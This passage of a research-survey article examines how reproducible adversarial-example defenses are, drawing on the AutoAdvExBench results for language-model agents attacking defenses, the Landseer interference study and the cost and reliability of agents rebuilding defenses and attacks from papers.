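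Sabre's designers had also compared it with ME-Net, although they knew that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net. They said they chose ME-Net because it resembles Sabre and scores well under its own paper's evaluation. That resemblance was a good reason to test Sabre against the attack that broke ME-Net, but they didn't.

### From 211 papers with code to 46 that ran

Sabre's code at least ran. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found that most released defenses do not, at least not within a few hours. They were building a benchmark to test whether language models can break defenses by themselves, and needed as many working defenses as possible. They started with nearly all the papers posted over ten years on arXiv, a public archive of research papers:

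| Selection step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples, according to a simple text classifier | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defense, according to GPT-4o | 1,652 |
| Definitely a defense, with code, and different from the others chosen | 211 |
| Code ran | 46 |

Only 22% of the 211 papers reached the last step. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries, such as version 0.11 of the machine learning library TensorFlow, and missing instructions for installing the software or training the network. Carlini and colleagues stress that a failed attempt doesn't mean the paper is wrong, since in many cases they couldn't assemble a working set of libraries.

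The step from 1,652 papers to 211 doesn't measure how many defense papers release code, because it also removed close variants of defenses already chosen and papers that weren't about defenses. It removed most variants of adversarial training because the same attack works on all of them.

Raff successfully rebuilt 63.5% of methods without their code, but he sometimes spent years on a single paper, which makes that rate hard to compare with the 22%. The comparison still suggests that code without instructions or a working environment may save less time than expected.

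Code that runs may still not match the published result. The benchmark contains 51 implementations for the 46 papers, some written by other researchers. Carlini and colleagues say they may have used poor settings or simplified versions, so they warn against treating a successful attack in the benchmark as proof that the original defense fails. The benchmark also includes Barrage of Random Transforms, whose designers released no working program, so that entry presumably uses someone else's re-implementation.

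### Rewritten defenses are easier to break

The second part of the benchmark has 24 implementations from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote in 2020. These are defenses from the research literature, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. A defense counts as broken when an attack reduces its accuracy below half its clean accuracy.

| Attacker | Rewritten defenses broken | Original implementations broken |
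|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows come from the preprint. According to its text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six of the 51 original implementations, but a figure caption puts the number at nine. The last two rows come from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published at ICML that July. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may well score higher.

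The gap suggests that a clean re-implementation can make a defense look weaker than its original code would, because the attacker can see what each part does and calculate a usable gradient. This is mostly an advantage when comparing defenses, since robustness that disappears when the code is cleaned up didn't come from the defense's mechanism. But comparing a clean rebuild of one defense with the messy original code of another unfairly favors the second, because an attack may fail on it only because of the software.

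The agents' progress on the original code shows how often this happens. Carlini and colleagues split the attack into four tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far:

| Task | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense as a single function from image to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

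Half of the 40 failures came at the first task, before the agent had attacked anything. Many defenses process images with complicated Python code that the agent couldn't convert into array operations. With some randomized defenses, it had a correct version but rejected it because the outputs didn't match exactly. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on original code would be 11 out of 35, or 31%.

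That is still well below its 54% on the rewritten defenses, but code quality may not explain the rest of the gap. The two parts of the benchmark contain different defenses, and some of the originals are robust by the benchmark's standard. TRADES had 85.4% clean accuracy, so an attack would have to reduce its accuracy below 42.7% to count as successful. The released TRADES network keeps 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. A better test would attack the original and rewritten versions of the same defenses, with the same trained weights.

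An agent's failure is also weak evidence of how robust a defense is, as a comparison with researchers' earlier attacks shows. The last two columns may come from different networks, but that can't explain the largest gaps between them.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | After the best agent attack | After a strong attack by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 85.0% | 2.0% | Under 1% |
| Sabre, third release | 87.9% | 18.6% | 0% |
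| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11.3% |
| DiffPure | 91.1% | No valid attack | 46.8% |

### Landseer: code that also has to match its paper

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) wanted to combine defenses in one system, so they first checked whether each defense reproduced its published result to within 3%, a higher standard than getting the code to run. They collected 35 methods from the previous 12 years. Some protect against adversarial examples, while others remove corrupted training data, protect privacy, reduce unfairness, explain a network's decisions or help prove who owns it.

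| Stage | Methods left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Selected papers | 35 | – |
| Public code | 24 | 11 had none |
| Designers' own code, for images | 20 | Four were for tables of data, including both third-party versions |
| Worked and gave consistent results | 14 | Six had bugs that the group couldn't fix |

Sharma and colleagues describe all 14 methods as reproducible and replicable. By replicable they mean that the code gives consistent results on other data or after modification. Elsewhere they mention two methods that were replicable but did not reproduce their published results, so only 12 may have matched their papers. They prepared 11 methods to be combined with one another.

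Some of the 14 needed no changes, and others needed newer packages, a newer version of Python or updated function calls. After making such changes, the group repeated the original experiments and checked again that the results were within 3%. They also found missing settings and code that relied on old graphics hardware or obsolete libraries. To run methods that needed incompatible software, they put each one in a container, a package that holds a program together with the exact libraries it needs. Containers would also help with ordinary comparisons of defenses, because nobody would have to alter a defense to run it alongside the others.

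The 14 successes are 70% of the 20 methods the group tried to run, far above the 22% for *AutoAdvExBench*. The group fixed outdated code where it could, while Carlini and colleagues gave up after a few hours, and the two selections of papers were very different. As a share of the original 35, the rate is 40%. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a larger study by Olszewski and colleagues, *Get in, Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), which they say found about 20% of papers replicable. Each percentage depends on what the researchers counted as a success and how long they kept trying, so none is a general success rate for released code.

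The 3% tolerance is sensible for catching a broken program but too wide for ranking defenses with similar accuracy. If two defenses each come within three points of their published accuracy, the difference between them can be off by up to six points. The four leading networks that Pang and colleagues listed were within one point of each other.

### Measuring interference between defenses

Landseer's main purpose is to find out whether one defense spoils another. Sharma and colleagues ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, a small classifier. Let $m(C)$ be a score for a combination $C$, such as its accuracy on adversarial examples, and let $C\setminus t$ be the same combination without defense $t$. The interference from adding $t$ is

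$$I_t = m(C) - m(C\setminus t).$$

They ignore changes below 2%, call changes of 2% to 5% moderate, and call larger ones severe. When a large combination shows interference, they remove defenses one at a time to find the smallest combination that still shows it. They also test whether the order matters when two defenses act at the same stage, such as before training.

This extends the subtraction used in the two-by-two comparisons with adversarial training to several defenses at once. In one result, adding a second robustness defense after adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarial examples by more than 5%. Unless the group made new adversarial examples for each combination, this gain may be no more real than those first reported for k-WTA and thermometer encoding.

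The thresholds are also too low for single runs. Sharma and colleagues chose the 3% tolerance for reproducing papers because they consider that much variation between runs normal, yet they count a 2% change as moderate interference. Some of the moderate cases could therefore be due to chance. Landseer can repeat a combination with different random seeds, which would help separate real interference from noise.

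Training settings are another confounder. Sharma and colleagues kept each defense's original optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and they count any harm from a mismatch as interference between the defenses. Pang and colleagues had found that switching PGD training from SGD to AdamW cut robust accuracy by 6.4 points. Under Landseer's thresholds, a drop that large would count as severe interference, even though the two mechanisms might work well together with a shared optimizer.

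When two defenses are combined, each needs its own score, as a disagreement between Landseer and an earlier experiment shows. Landseer found that adversarial training conflicts with fingerprinting, which identifies stolen copies of a network. The earlier experiment reported no conflict, but it measured only whether the fingerprint still worked, not whether the network was still robust. It also used a different form of adversarial training, so both results may be right.

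### Rebuilding defenses with AI agents

If language models could rebuild defenses reliably, comparison studies would no longer depend on old software or on a few researchers' spare time. In the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues paid only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At that price, an evaluator could have the same defense rebuilt independently several times and see how much the scores differ.

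Reliability is the harder part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to produce working versions of 20 of the 51 defenses, even when given the code. Giving the models the paper as well didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Carlini and colleagues think the models got stuck before a description of the defense would have been useful. For attacks on chatbots, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used an AI agent to turn papers into working programs. Most of the rebuilt attacks came close to their published success rates, but one was 20 points above its published rate and another was nearly 12 below.

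Errors that large would change most rankings of defenses. An evaluator can catch them by comparing the rebuild with a published result on the same dataset and network, if one exists. Agreement among several rebuilds by the same model is weaker evidence, because the model may make the same mistake on an unclear sentence every time.
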